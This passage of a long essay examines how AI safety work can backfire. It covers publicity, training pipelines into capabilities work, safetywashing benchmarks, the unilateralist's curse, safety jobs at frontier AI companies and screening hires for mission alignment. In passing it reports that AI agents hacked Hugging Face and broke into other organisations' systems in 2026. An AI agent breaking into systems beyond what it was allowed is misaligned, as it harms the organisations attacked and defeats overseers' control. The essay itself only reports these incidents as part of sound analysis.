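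The same publicity also produced safeguards. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with safety advocates for two early successes: the British institute that tests frontier models and the international summit at Bletchley Park. A fair account of the publicity has to weigh the institute against the companies, but there is no common unit for comparing them.

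Landau-Taylor expects the mistake to be repeated with governments. If campaigners convince the American government that AI will decide humanity's future, he predicts, it will take over the research and run it for military purposes, as it has done with other powerful technologies. One reader had already made the same prediction. Another thought that government attention would help safety more than capabilities, because the world spent only about $0.1 billion a year on safety, against $200 billion on capabilities, so a government could multiply safety spending many times over but not capabilities spending. These are rough figures from a forum comment, but the gap is so large that the argument would hold even if they were well off. However, a government afraid of a rival might not choose to spend its money on safety, and the argument doesn't account for this.

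### Trained people who move to capabilities work

Field-building programmes teach people how modern AI works and introduce them to others who build it. Some participants then take jobs making models more capable, because the work is interesting or well paid, or because they couldn't get a safety job. The programme has supplied staff to the companies whose progress worried its organisers.

According to Landau-Taylor, safety advocates built a recruiting pipeline that supplies a substantial share of the top researchers at the leading AI companies. From 2015, the heads of those companies could speak and recruit at effective altruism conferences with the support of the movement's leaders. In 2022, prominent figures began to criticise the companies publicly, and the practice became contentious but did not entirely stop. He does not say how many people were involved.

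The usual reply is that a company will fill a vacancy anyway, so if a graduate of a safety course takes the job, the harm is only the difference between that person and the next candidate. The numbers also look reassuring at first. The four frontier companies in Parmy Olson's column have more than 11,000 employees. If a programme trained 100 people, and ten went into capabilities work and 90 into safety, it would add less than 0.1% to the companies' workforce and 3% to a safety workforce of 3,000.

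However, headcounts are a poor guide to how much a group speeds up AI progress if a few people have most of the effect. Christiano, who worked on safety, guessed that he was among the top 100 people accelerating AI. In the discussion of his post, he said the "big argument" for negative impact was that safety-minded people were involved in training language models, and he thought this a better argument than anything about RLHF. The career of a field-building programme's most talented graduate may therefore matter more than the average outcome.

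Fellowships and courses could measure much of this, because they know who took part. They could publish how many former participants now work on capabilities and how senior they are. Those figures would not show who would otherwise have held those jobs, or whether the participants would have gone into AI anyway. It would also remain unclear how to classify safety staff at frontier companies, whose effect has long been disputed.

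### Advocacy that discredits later efforts

A careless campaign can damage trust that other people need. If a group makes an exaggerated claim or backs an unworkable law, officials or journalists may come to associate the whole subject with that mistake and stop listening to better-informed people who approach them later. The group may never notice the harm, because most of it falls on others.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht applies this argument to street protest. He thinks a popular movement would probably do more harm than good, because the public could associate serious organisations with protesters it sees as cranks. He also believes the field has lost an early advantage. Advocates were often the first to explain advanced AI to a minister, but politicians have now heard of it and already have a first impression.

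Organisers of AI safety protests have little control over their image. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, AI-generated coverage of a March protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office illustrated the event with a pink-haired woman screaming into a megaphone in front of a banner about jobs. The article nevertheless argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. The existing approach has drawbacks too. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes a Social Change Lab report that found most advocacy slow, led by experts and cut off from the wider public.

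Quiet expert advocacy can also damage the field's reputation if outsiders find the experts' claims far-fetched. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for accountability in the use of AI, argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that extreme positions, both optimistic and pessimistic, lead to weak analysis and hinder effective governance. Some people inside the field have a related worry. Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) varied widely in what they saw as the AI safety movement's mistakes, but too much reliance on theoretical argument was among the most common answers.

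Surveys could test the predictions made by both sides of the dispute over protest, for instance by asking people how much they trust a research institute before and after they read about a protest by a different group. An effect on legislation would be much harder to establish, because a bill that fails after a protest campaign might have failed anyway, or might never have reached a vote without the campaign.

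### Research that gives false assurance

A safety test can do harm by making a dangerous model look safe. When researchers publish a test and a company reports a good score on it, the company or a regulator may become less cautious. If the test doesn't measure safety, they may allow the release of a dangerous model with more confidence than they would have had without the test. Bowkis and colleagues fear that automated safety research could have the same result.

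Much of the evidence concerns benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from a model's general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They combined these into a single capabilities score, using the weights that best separated the models, and this score accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capabilities score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark, as a correlation from −100% (exactly opposite rankings) to 100% (identical rankings).

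The table shows some of the results. In every row a higher score on the benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising strong models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
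| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The average correlation between ordinary capability benchmarks is 67.5%, so the first four safety benchmarks are hard to tell apart from tests of ability. Around half of the benchmarks in the study had this problem. A company can raise its score on them by training a larger model, then present the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing". It matters because, as the negative figures show, the same larger model will tend to be more sycophantic and know more about weapons. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that people might reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because it is capable enough to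 produce harmful material, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 can't.

A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capabilities may still measure something useful, such as knowledge of moral norms. But as Ren and colleagues point out, the correlation suggests that the problem will shrink as models improve and that safety researchers should work on something else. They go much further when they conclude that alignment theory, the tradition of reasoning from expected future risks to research problems, is counterproductive, which correlations between existing tests cannot settle. Several of them work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit with its own views on which research deserves support.

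Later measurements confirm part of the finding and complicate the rest. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Model rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to correlate more strongly with rankings on capability benchmarks than with those on other benchmarks of the same safety topic. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so models that ranked high on capability tended to rank low on these benchmarks. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that two tests of the same topic may agree weakly only because the topic has several sides. They also found that sharing a scoring method, especially grading by another AI model, made two benchmarks more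 alike than sharing a topic did.

Results on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, can be misleading. In one question, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model may answer John, but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias measure that companies report when they release a model.

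Bias is a long way from extinction, but tests of AI agents, which are closer to the risks that worry this field, have similar faults. Five independent researchers, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four of these tests. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each as safe or unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time is right 52.7% of the time and catches everything:

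F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which can at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues also compared how three of the tests ranked the same 18 models. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. A model can do well on AgentHarm simply because it is too incompetent to finish the task. The tests measure different behaviour, so they need not agree, but a company that chose the safest model by a single score could easily choose badly. The study is small and ran each model only once per test. Among the first seven models, doing well on one test seemed to mean doing badly on another, but this pattern disappeared once the researchers had tested all 18.

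These studies show that test scores can mislead, but they do not trace any decision to release a dangerous model to a misleading score. Critics have argued that RLHF gives false assurance because it can hide a model's faults without fixing them. Christiano replied that companies without RLHF would have hidden the same faults by cruder means, and that it was too optimistic to expect small, visible failures to force anyone to fix them thoroughly. His reply is persuasive about companies in a hurry, but less so about regulators, who might have asked for better evidence if nobody had offered them a score.

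Weak research also makes hiring harder. Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing: people treat whatever a safety team publishes as safety work, companies want good publicity, and researchers describe their projects in terms that appeal to grantmakers. An employer who counts an applicant's safety papers may therefore be counting capabilities work that was labelled as safety work.

### The unilateralist's curse

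Most people who consider a risky project in this field will probably judge it sensibly. That is little comfort if one mistaken group is enough to go ahead. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe a situation in which several actors all want what is best for everyone, each can start a project alone, and each judges its value with some error. If the project is in truth harmful, it goes ahead whenever at least one of them overrates it enough. With N actors, each with a probability p of mistaking the harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one proceeds is

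P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten actors each have an independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. This is true even if none of them is selfish or biased towards action. The most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the more people make estimates, the further the highest one is likely to be from the truth. Someone who thinks founding OpenAI was a mistake can explain it this way without assuming bad motives.

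The formula assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If all ten think alike, they count as one actor and the chance falls to 10%. If they form five pairs who always agree, it is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. People in AI safety read many of the same things and often trained together, so 65% is probably too high for ten organisations in the field. But shared opinions also make it more likely that all ten will favour the harmful project, leaving nobody to object. This would almost never happen with ten independent actors, but it happens 10% of the time when all ten think alike.

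Bostrom and colleagues propose that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. The actors can share their information first. If that is impossible, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In their model, where good and bad projects are equally common, a lone actor should proceed on any positive estimate. With two actors, each should require an estimate at least 0.54 times the size of a typical error, and with four, at least as large as a typical error. The actors can also leave the decision to a vote or an institution. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at a conference the following February.

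The three philosophers themselves raise the obvious objection that much of history's progress came from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. The philosophers reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. Their model can't show whether AI safety today is too deferential or too reckless.

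### How much caution is worth its cost

The curse comes up in the field's arguments about which founders to back. A reader of *AI safety undervalues founders* argued that founders in this field should avoid risk because a safety project can do as much harm as good. An ordinary investor can back many wild ideas and profit if a few succeed, since the most they can lose is their original stake, but the harm from a portfolio of wild safety projects has no such limit.

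Ryan Kidd, who wrote the post and helped to build MATS, agreed that founders might need to be cautious but thought the danger was exaggerated. He argued that so much money and talent already goes into making AI more capable that most safety start-ups would find it hard to do significant harm, let alone harm greater than their expected benefit. He made exceptions for new frontier AI companies, "toxic" advocacy groups, and possibly for firms such as Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

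His argument is a strong answer to the fear that safety work will speed up capabilities, and Christiano's defence of RLHF relies on the same comparison of scale. But it does not cover harms that a small group can do however much money goes into capabilities, such as spoiling a minister's opinion of the whole field or misleading a regulator with a bad test. The methods of a start-up that sells safety tests therefore deserve closer scrutiny than its effect on the pace of AI.

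Excessive caution also does damage. Christiano warned that a safety community which avoided everything that made AI more useful might end up avoiding engineering altogether, and then nobody in it would know how to make a good idea work. Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the unilateralist's curse operates in reverse when any one person can block a project. If a good project needs the approval of all ten reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it as bad, they will reject it about 65% of the time. If at least six of the ten must vote against it to reject it, the chance of a wrong rejection falls to about one in 6,800. This lower figure also depends on the reviewers' errors being independent, and reviewers who learned the subject from the same people would do much worse.

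## Safety jobs inside companies that build frontier AI

People in the field have argued for years about whether someone who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe should take a safety job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Safety work anywhere can backfire by making AI easier to sell, but the danger is most direct at these companies, because a researcher who finds a useful technique hands it to the company that will sell the product.

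### Safety jobs and other jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024) recommends considering four kinds of job at these companies: technical safety research and engineering, some governance work, writing and applying the company's rules for releasing models, and information security. 80,000 Hours thinks nearly all other jobs, including training larger models, sales, fundraising and human resources, mainly help the company succeed and so bring more powerful AI sooner. It advises readers to avoid these jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about strengthening the company.

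The value of some jobs depends on the employer. 80,000 Hours guesses that security work does good even at an irresponsible company, because protecting a powerful model from theft is probably useful whoever owns it. It does not think the same of communications work. Among capabilities jobs, it considered building larger models with more data and computing power the most likely to speed up progress, and fine-tuning or building applications less likely to, as of 2024, though this may have changed since.

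### How the companies hire, and what they pay

These companies offer a large share of the openings. The 80,000 Hours job board lists 95 safety, policy and security vacancies at three of them, with 39 at Anthropic and 28 each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Among the non-profits on the same board, FAR.AI has 17 vacancies and Redwood Research has five.

Companies mostly give the work of putting safety methods into products to engineers they already employ, so outsiders have a better chance of getting a research job. Managers who spoke to MATS said that companies would consider outside candidates for safety research who had particular expertise, such as in evaluating language models, or strong mission alignment. An engineer who is worried about AI risk and wants to work on the product itself usually has to spend years in ordinary engineering first, quite possibly in a job that 80,000 Hours would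 advise against.

80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for risk-reducing jobs to apply for other roles instead during the hiring process. It also warns that a role can change after someone accepts it.

Some hires are neither engineers nor laboratory scientists. Joe Carlsmith, for example, had worked since 2019 at Coefficient Giving, where a new team was examining the beliefs behind its choice of causes. He left to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude, and the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

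By all accounts the pay is very high, but firm figures are hard to find. The forum post *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* describes technical staff as extremely well paid but gives no numbers, and the 80,000 Hours guide gives none either. On the non-profit side, 80,000 Hours advertised a London job in 2026 finding and tracking candidates for its headhunting service, at £112,000 to £130,000. The main funder of 80,000 Hours is the largest in the field, so smaller groups may well pay less.

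Frontier AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares, which staff receive only if they stay for a certain time. These "golden handcuffs" sometimes lead people who think they ought to leave to put it off. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 in protest at the race to build more powerful AI, left two months before his shares were due, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. He may have given up a great deal, since Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

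The shares can also make it harder to get the next job. 80,000 Hours notes that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still has a financial stake in a company they are supposed to examine, and evaluators are now hiring quickly. But a few years of high pay can also let a person save enough to quit, or to take a badly paid job later.

### Why some worried people take these jobs

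The usual argument for doing safety work inside a frontier AI company starts with access. A researcher there may have stronger models, more computing power and better-informed colleagues than one outside, and someone who writes release rules can talk to the people who will have to follow them. Outsiders sometimes get access too. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records after its agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But the outside researchers needed OpenAI's permission, whereas two of its own safety staff worked on the investigation as part of their jobs.

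Insiders may also influence other companies. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy that tied safety measures to how capable its models became, and 80,000 Hours believes this led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies within about a year. This is probably the best example of safety work at one company spreading to its rivals. However, the policies are voluntary, so investors could influence a company to rewrite a policy that its safety staff helped shape.

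Some people argue that a careful company should stay at the frontier of AI development so that it could warn the world about dangers it found in its own models and use those models to defend against other developers' models. If such a company exists, even an ordinary job there might reduce risk. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility seriously but says that the "tightrope seems difficult to walk".

According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would be as responsible. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was speaking for himself, said companies keep building partly because they fear less responsible competitors and partly because of commercial pressure. People at several companies can all believe their rivals are less responsible, and then all of the companies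 speed up.

Some also argue that faster AI progress does less harm than it seems. If computing power keeps growing whatever AI researchers do, a delay now could be followed by a more sudden jump later, with less time to adapt. 80,000 Hours points out that OpenAI has used this argument while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was pursuing large ventures to increase the supply of computing power. That casts doubt on his sincerity, but the argument could still be right.

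### Why others would refuse

Remmelt Ellen argued in early 2024, in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, that even safety jobs do more harm than good. He thinks safety researchers cannot catch up, because they are looking for general ways to contain models while other engineers keep making those models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. He also argues that tools for inspecting and aligning models help the company sell them, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building those capabilities. He expects companies' priorities to shift under competitive pressure.

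Most of the disagreement with 80,000 Hours is about the first of these claims. 80,000 Hours accepts that alignment research can speed AI up, but guesses that a lot of it still reduces risk overall. If nobody can make very capable AI safe by these methods, that guess is wrong, and even the best safety team mainly provides reassurance. Neither side can prove its case, but people inside the companies concede more to Ellen than one might expect. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. According to Nolan, Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Both were still working there, so they presumably thought the attempt worthwhile.

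Critics add that staff who worry about AI risk lend the company credibility. A company can point to its safety team when it talks to legislators or idealistic graduates, whether or not the team can stop anything. The harm is hard to measure, and the criticism applies less to researchers who publish results that embarrass their employer.

80,000 Hours is not convinced by the common argument that taking an ethically doubtful job is defensible because someone else would do it anyway. Companies usually offer a job to the person they think will do it best, so the next candidate would probably have done less, and fast hiring at high salaries suggests that the companies are short of good people. By the same reasoning, someone unusually good at safety work adds more by taking a safety job, provided that the work reduces risk.

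Others defend capabilities jobs as training for safety work. An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that one more person would add very little to capabilities research, while safety would gain someone with rare experience. The expert noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, and so estimated that one more person would add only a six-thousandth to the effort. That estimate wrongly treats all researchers as equally productive. 80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to excuse unethical behaviour, but does not rule it out completely.

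Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted feared that staff would come to take the risks less seriously simply because of the colleagues around them. 80,000 Hours adds that managers will sincerely describe their company's work as beneficial, partly because people who doubt this are less likely to work there. Recent statements from Anthropic employees suggest that at least some still take the risks seriously. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Marks said that more senior employees were more worried. Such people might still lose the ability to judge whether their own employer is making things better. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon also claimed executives and senior researchers tone down in the press what they say in private.

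Junior staff have the least power to change the company. 80,000 Hours says that hoping to influence a company's culture or decisions should not be a big reason to join. Criticism carries more weight when it comes from high performers, it can hold back the critic's career, and someone who argues badly for caution may persuade colleagues that there is no good case for it. 80,000 Hours suggests that employees spend almost all their working time on doing their own jobs well, which is sensible advice but leaves them little time to press the company to act more responsibly.

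### The dispute over the job board

80,000 Hours gives advice and also sends candidates to these companies through its job board. In early 2024 the board still listed some jobs there that had little to do with safety, on the grounds that they could be a good career step. Ellen had complained about listings for IT support and product engineering.

*Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024) explains that 80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise its guide because the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about people working for frontier companies. In July, the LessWrong writer Raemon argued in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* that effective altruist organisations should stop giving OpenAI free resources. He accused the company of being manipulative and reckless and of neglecting existential safety, but thought that some individuals might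 still have good reason to work there. He also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, though he found that case less clear.

80,000 Hours kept OpenAI on its job board but restricted the listings to security and direct safety work. It now marks all three companies "AI safety, policy & security roles only". This restriction addresses the complaint about IT support, but not Ellen's main objection, which is to the safety jobs themselves. It only partly addresses Raemon's objection, because a company he considers untrustworthy still gets help finding able people.

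In other respects 80,000 Hours has become more insistent that people should work on AI. In July 2026 the manager of its job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years. About 88% of the board's users were already clicking only or mostly on jobs related to transformative AI, so its decisions about which jobs at AI companies to list affect most of its users.

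80,000 Hours discloses that it has connections to Anthropic, one of the companies it writes about. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers deciding between Anthropic and a non-profit should know this, though it doesn't make the advice wrong, and the guide is quite critical in places.

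### Resignations, letters and dismissals

Staff have tried to change these companies both from inside and by leaving. Their most effective action so far came in autumn 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for alleged dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, for reasons unrelated to caution, and he regained control. AI companies depend on their staff, but such a threat works only if most of the workforce backs it, and safety teams are a small minority.

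OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much more capable than people. The team reportedly did not receive what it was promised, and several senior members left in spring 2024, complaining of a lack of support. One of the team's leaders, Jan Leike, said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to NDTV. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

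The departures exposed OpenAI's use of financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in its leaders, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the agreements after a public outcry in May 2024. Former staff have been freer to speak since then, so later resignations are better evidence of what happens inside the company.

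Some people gained influence after leaving frontier companies. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, a page for these companies' staff, mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group. It also says that current OpenAI employees got the company to make commitments about its political activities. 80,000 Hours wants readers to follow these successful examples, and it does not say how many others tried and failed.

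The 2026 departures had different causes, not all of them related to extinction. In February Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising. In the same week Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a letter about how hard it was to let values govern what people did, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition about a contract with the Pentagon and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. He resigned in July because he thought the contract Google signed set no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google says it opposes the use of AI for domestic mass surveillance, and for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight.

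A much larger group, more than 1,300 employees of several companies, signed an open letter that month. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) says the letter urged the American government to slow AI development so that safety and security could catch up. Nolan describes a narrower request, for tools that would make it possible to slow automated AI development. The signatories included vice presidents at Meta and Google, according to WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026). Glass.ai had counted only 373 safety staff at four leading companies, not including Meta, so many of the signatories probably worked on something else.

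Nolan partly credits the letter for OpenAI and Anthropic pausing some training to investigate how their models had broken into other organisations' systems, though the break-ins alone might have been enough to cause the pauses. The effect was limited, since OpenAI began on 28 August to train a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. President Trump has dismissed the need for a slowdown.

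Coxon's resignation in September reached far more people. AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that his posts had an audience of more than 100 million overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. It is uncertain how much of this attention was due to Coxon, because the hacking incidents had already alarmed people.

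Coxon's case is weak evidence about safety jobs, though, because he never had one. He spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He joined Anthropic earlier in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, so that reputation helped the company recruit a capabilities researcher. He accepted that his departure alone would not slow the race. A resignation can attract attention because the person worked at the company, but each person can draw attention this way only once, and the company can then hire someone less worried.

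Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They say it punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that he was told on his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ, he denies sharing company secrets. In an open letter, the three say they spoke to outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

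The public accounts do not settle who is right. The letter contains evidence for both sides of the argument about taking such jobs. Its authors say that until then they could disagree openly and OpenAI encouraged them to consult independent experts, but they now fear that former colleagues are afraid to speak. OpenAI says it agrees with their recommendations, which include keeping its promise to let outside evaluators in.

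The dismissals also complicate the best-known advice for people who accept these jobs. 80,000 Hours tells them above all to stay in close contact with outsiders who share their concern, and suggests that researchers might spend some of their working time with an outside safety group. If Balesni's account is accurate, he was dismissed for such contact. Anyone offered a job at one of these companies would do well to get its rules on outside contact in writing before signing.

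## Screening candidates for concern about AI risk

AI safety organisations sometimes turn down excellent applicants for doubting that the organisation's work matters, which few other employers would do. They look for mission alignment, meaning that a candidate shares their aim of reducing severe risk from AI. This requirement shrinks an already small pool of suitable candidates, so it needs a better justification than the wish to work with like-minded people.

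### Choices that supervisors cannot check

Senior staff don't have time to review every choice their employees make, but they can leave most choices to employees who want what the organisation wants. Many of these choices are also hard to check. A manager can read a researcher's finished paper, but it is much harder to find out which experiments the researcher decided not to run, whether they rechecked an awkward result, or what they told a friend at a frontier company over lunch. A policy adviser who meets a minister alone decides on the spot what to stress and what to concede.

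In 2005 the economists Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak put a version of this idea into a formal model, *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*. A worker chooses how much effort, e, to put into a project. Effort is measured so that e is also the probability of success, and it costs the worker e²/2. Success is worth π to the employer. It is also worth θ to a worker who cares about the mission, while θ is zero for one who doesn't. The employer can't see effort, so it pays a basic wage plus a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. A worker who gains b + θ from success will choose

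e = b + θ

The employer keeps π − b from each success, so it picks the bonus that makes (π − b)(b + θ) as large as possible:

b = (π − θ) / 2, which gives e = (π + θ) / 2

This holds if the worker values success less than the employer does (θ < π) and has no better offer elsewhere. Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time, so the employer can expect (0.8 − 0.4) × 0.4 = 0.16 before paying the basic wage. If the worker values success at 0.4, the best bonus falls to 0.2, the success rate rises to 60%, and the employer can expect (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36. A worker who succeeds more often for a smaller bonus should appeal to a non-profit that cannot match the salaries at technology companies.

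The value of θ depends on how well the worker's mission matches the employer's. In the model, workers devoted to the employer's mission work harder than those devoted to a different one. General idealism is therefore not enough, and a safety organisation has some reason to ask candidates about their concern for AI risk in particular.

However, Besley and Ghatak's model assumes that more effort always helps the employer, so it leaves out these organisations' greatest worry, that an energetic employee will push in a harmful direction. The basic model also assumes that employers can see what motivates each worker, whereas safety organisations interview candidates because they can't see this.

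### Talent and public spirit in Zambia

People who recruit for good causes often fear that offers of pay and promotion will attract able applicants who don't care about the work. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that tested this. Zambia's government was recruiting for a new job, community health assistant, in 48 districts. The recruitment posters were about serving the community in half of the districts, chosen at random, and about building a career in the health service in the other half. The job and the pay were the same everywhere, and all recruits learned about the career prospects once they had been chosen. Later differences between the two groups therefore came from who had applied and been chosen, not from what the job offered.

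The career posters did attract applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but the difference was confined to the less talented ones, whom the selection panels mostly rejected. The talented people whom the career posters added were as public-spirited as the others. Of the roughly 300 people who got the job, those recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits, and the proportion of underweight children in the areas they served was about 25% lower.

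This evidence is much better than the interviews behind most claims about hiring in AI safety, because the researchers assigned the posters at random and measured what the recruits achieved. It suggests that a safety organisation can advertise good pay and prospects and still hire committed staff, even if its applicants are less committed on average, provided that it selects carefully.

The health worker experiment is weaker evidence on whether to screen for concern about AI. Hardly anyone who applies to be a health worker doubts that malnutrition harms children, but a very good engineer may doubt that AI could cause human extinction. A health service can also count household visits, so it finds out fairly soon if it has hired badly. And the experiment didn't compare panels that asked about motivation with panels that didn't.

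### When screening is worth its cost

An employer can think of a hire as a gamble with two outcomes that matter. The employee produces a benefit B with probability p and does harm H with probability q, so the expected value of the hire is

EV = pB − qH

Suppose a good hire produces 100 units of benefit, a harmful hire does 200 units of damage, and an empty post is worth zero. Suppose also that an employer who ignores motivation has a 30% chance of making a good hire and a 20% chance of making a harmful one. The expected value is 30 − 40 = −10, so the employer would do better to hire nobody. If screening for concern about AI risk excludes some of the ablest candidates, the chance of a good hire might fall to 25%. If it also excludes some people who would have done damage, the chance of a harmful hire might fall to 10%. The expected value would then be 25 − 20 = +5.

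Screening reduces benefit by 0.05 × 100 = 5 and harm by 0.10 × H, so it is worthwhile only if H is above 50. The table shows how this comparison changes as the possible harm, H, grows.

| Harm (H) | Value without screening | Value with screening | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 26 | 23 | Hire without screening |
| 50 | 20 | 20 | No difference |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | Screen |
| 200 | −10 | 5 | Screen |
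| 300 | −30 | −5 | Leave the post empty |

These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p or q for any job in AI safety, but they help to show where people disagree. Someone who thinks a small non-profit can hardly do any harm puts H below 50 and should regard screening as a waste of talent. H is far higher for people who think that one misguided project could bring dangerous AI closer.

The quality of the screening matters as much as the size of the harm. If the same screening lowered p to 0.25 but q only to 0.18, it would reduce the expected harm by 0.02 × H and be better than hiring without screening only when H was above 250. But hiring has a negative value whenever H is above 150, with or without this screening. Screening this weak is therefore never the best choice, because the employer should hire without it when H is below 150 and leave the post empty when H is above 150.

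An engineer whom a safety organisation rejects may join a frontier company instead and do the harm the organisation feared anyway. So q should include only the harm that the job itself makes possible, through the skills, contacts and reputation it provides. This can include harm done years after the employee has left, which was the complaint about Epoch AI.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

Epoch AI is a non-profit that studies how fast AI is improving and why. It tracks the computing power developers use, estimates how quickly algorithms get better and builds benchmarks. Jaime Sevilla, its director, and Tamay Besiroglu, its associate director, helped found it in 2022. Its funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. One forum commenter put Open Philanthropy's grants at $9 million. Epoch asked for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there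 in December 2024.

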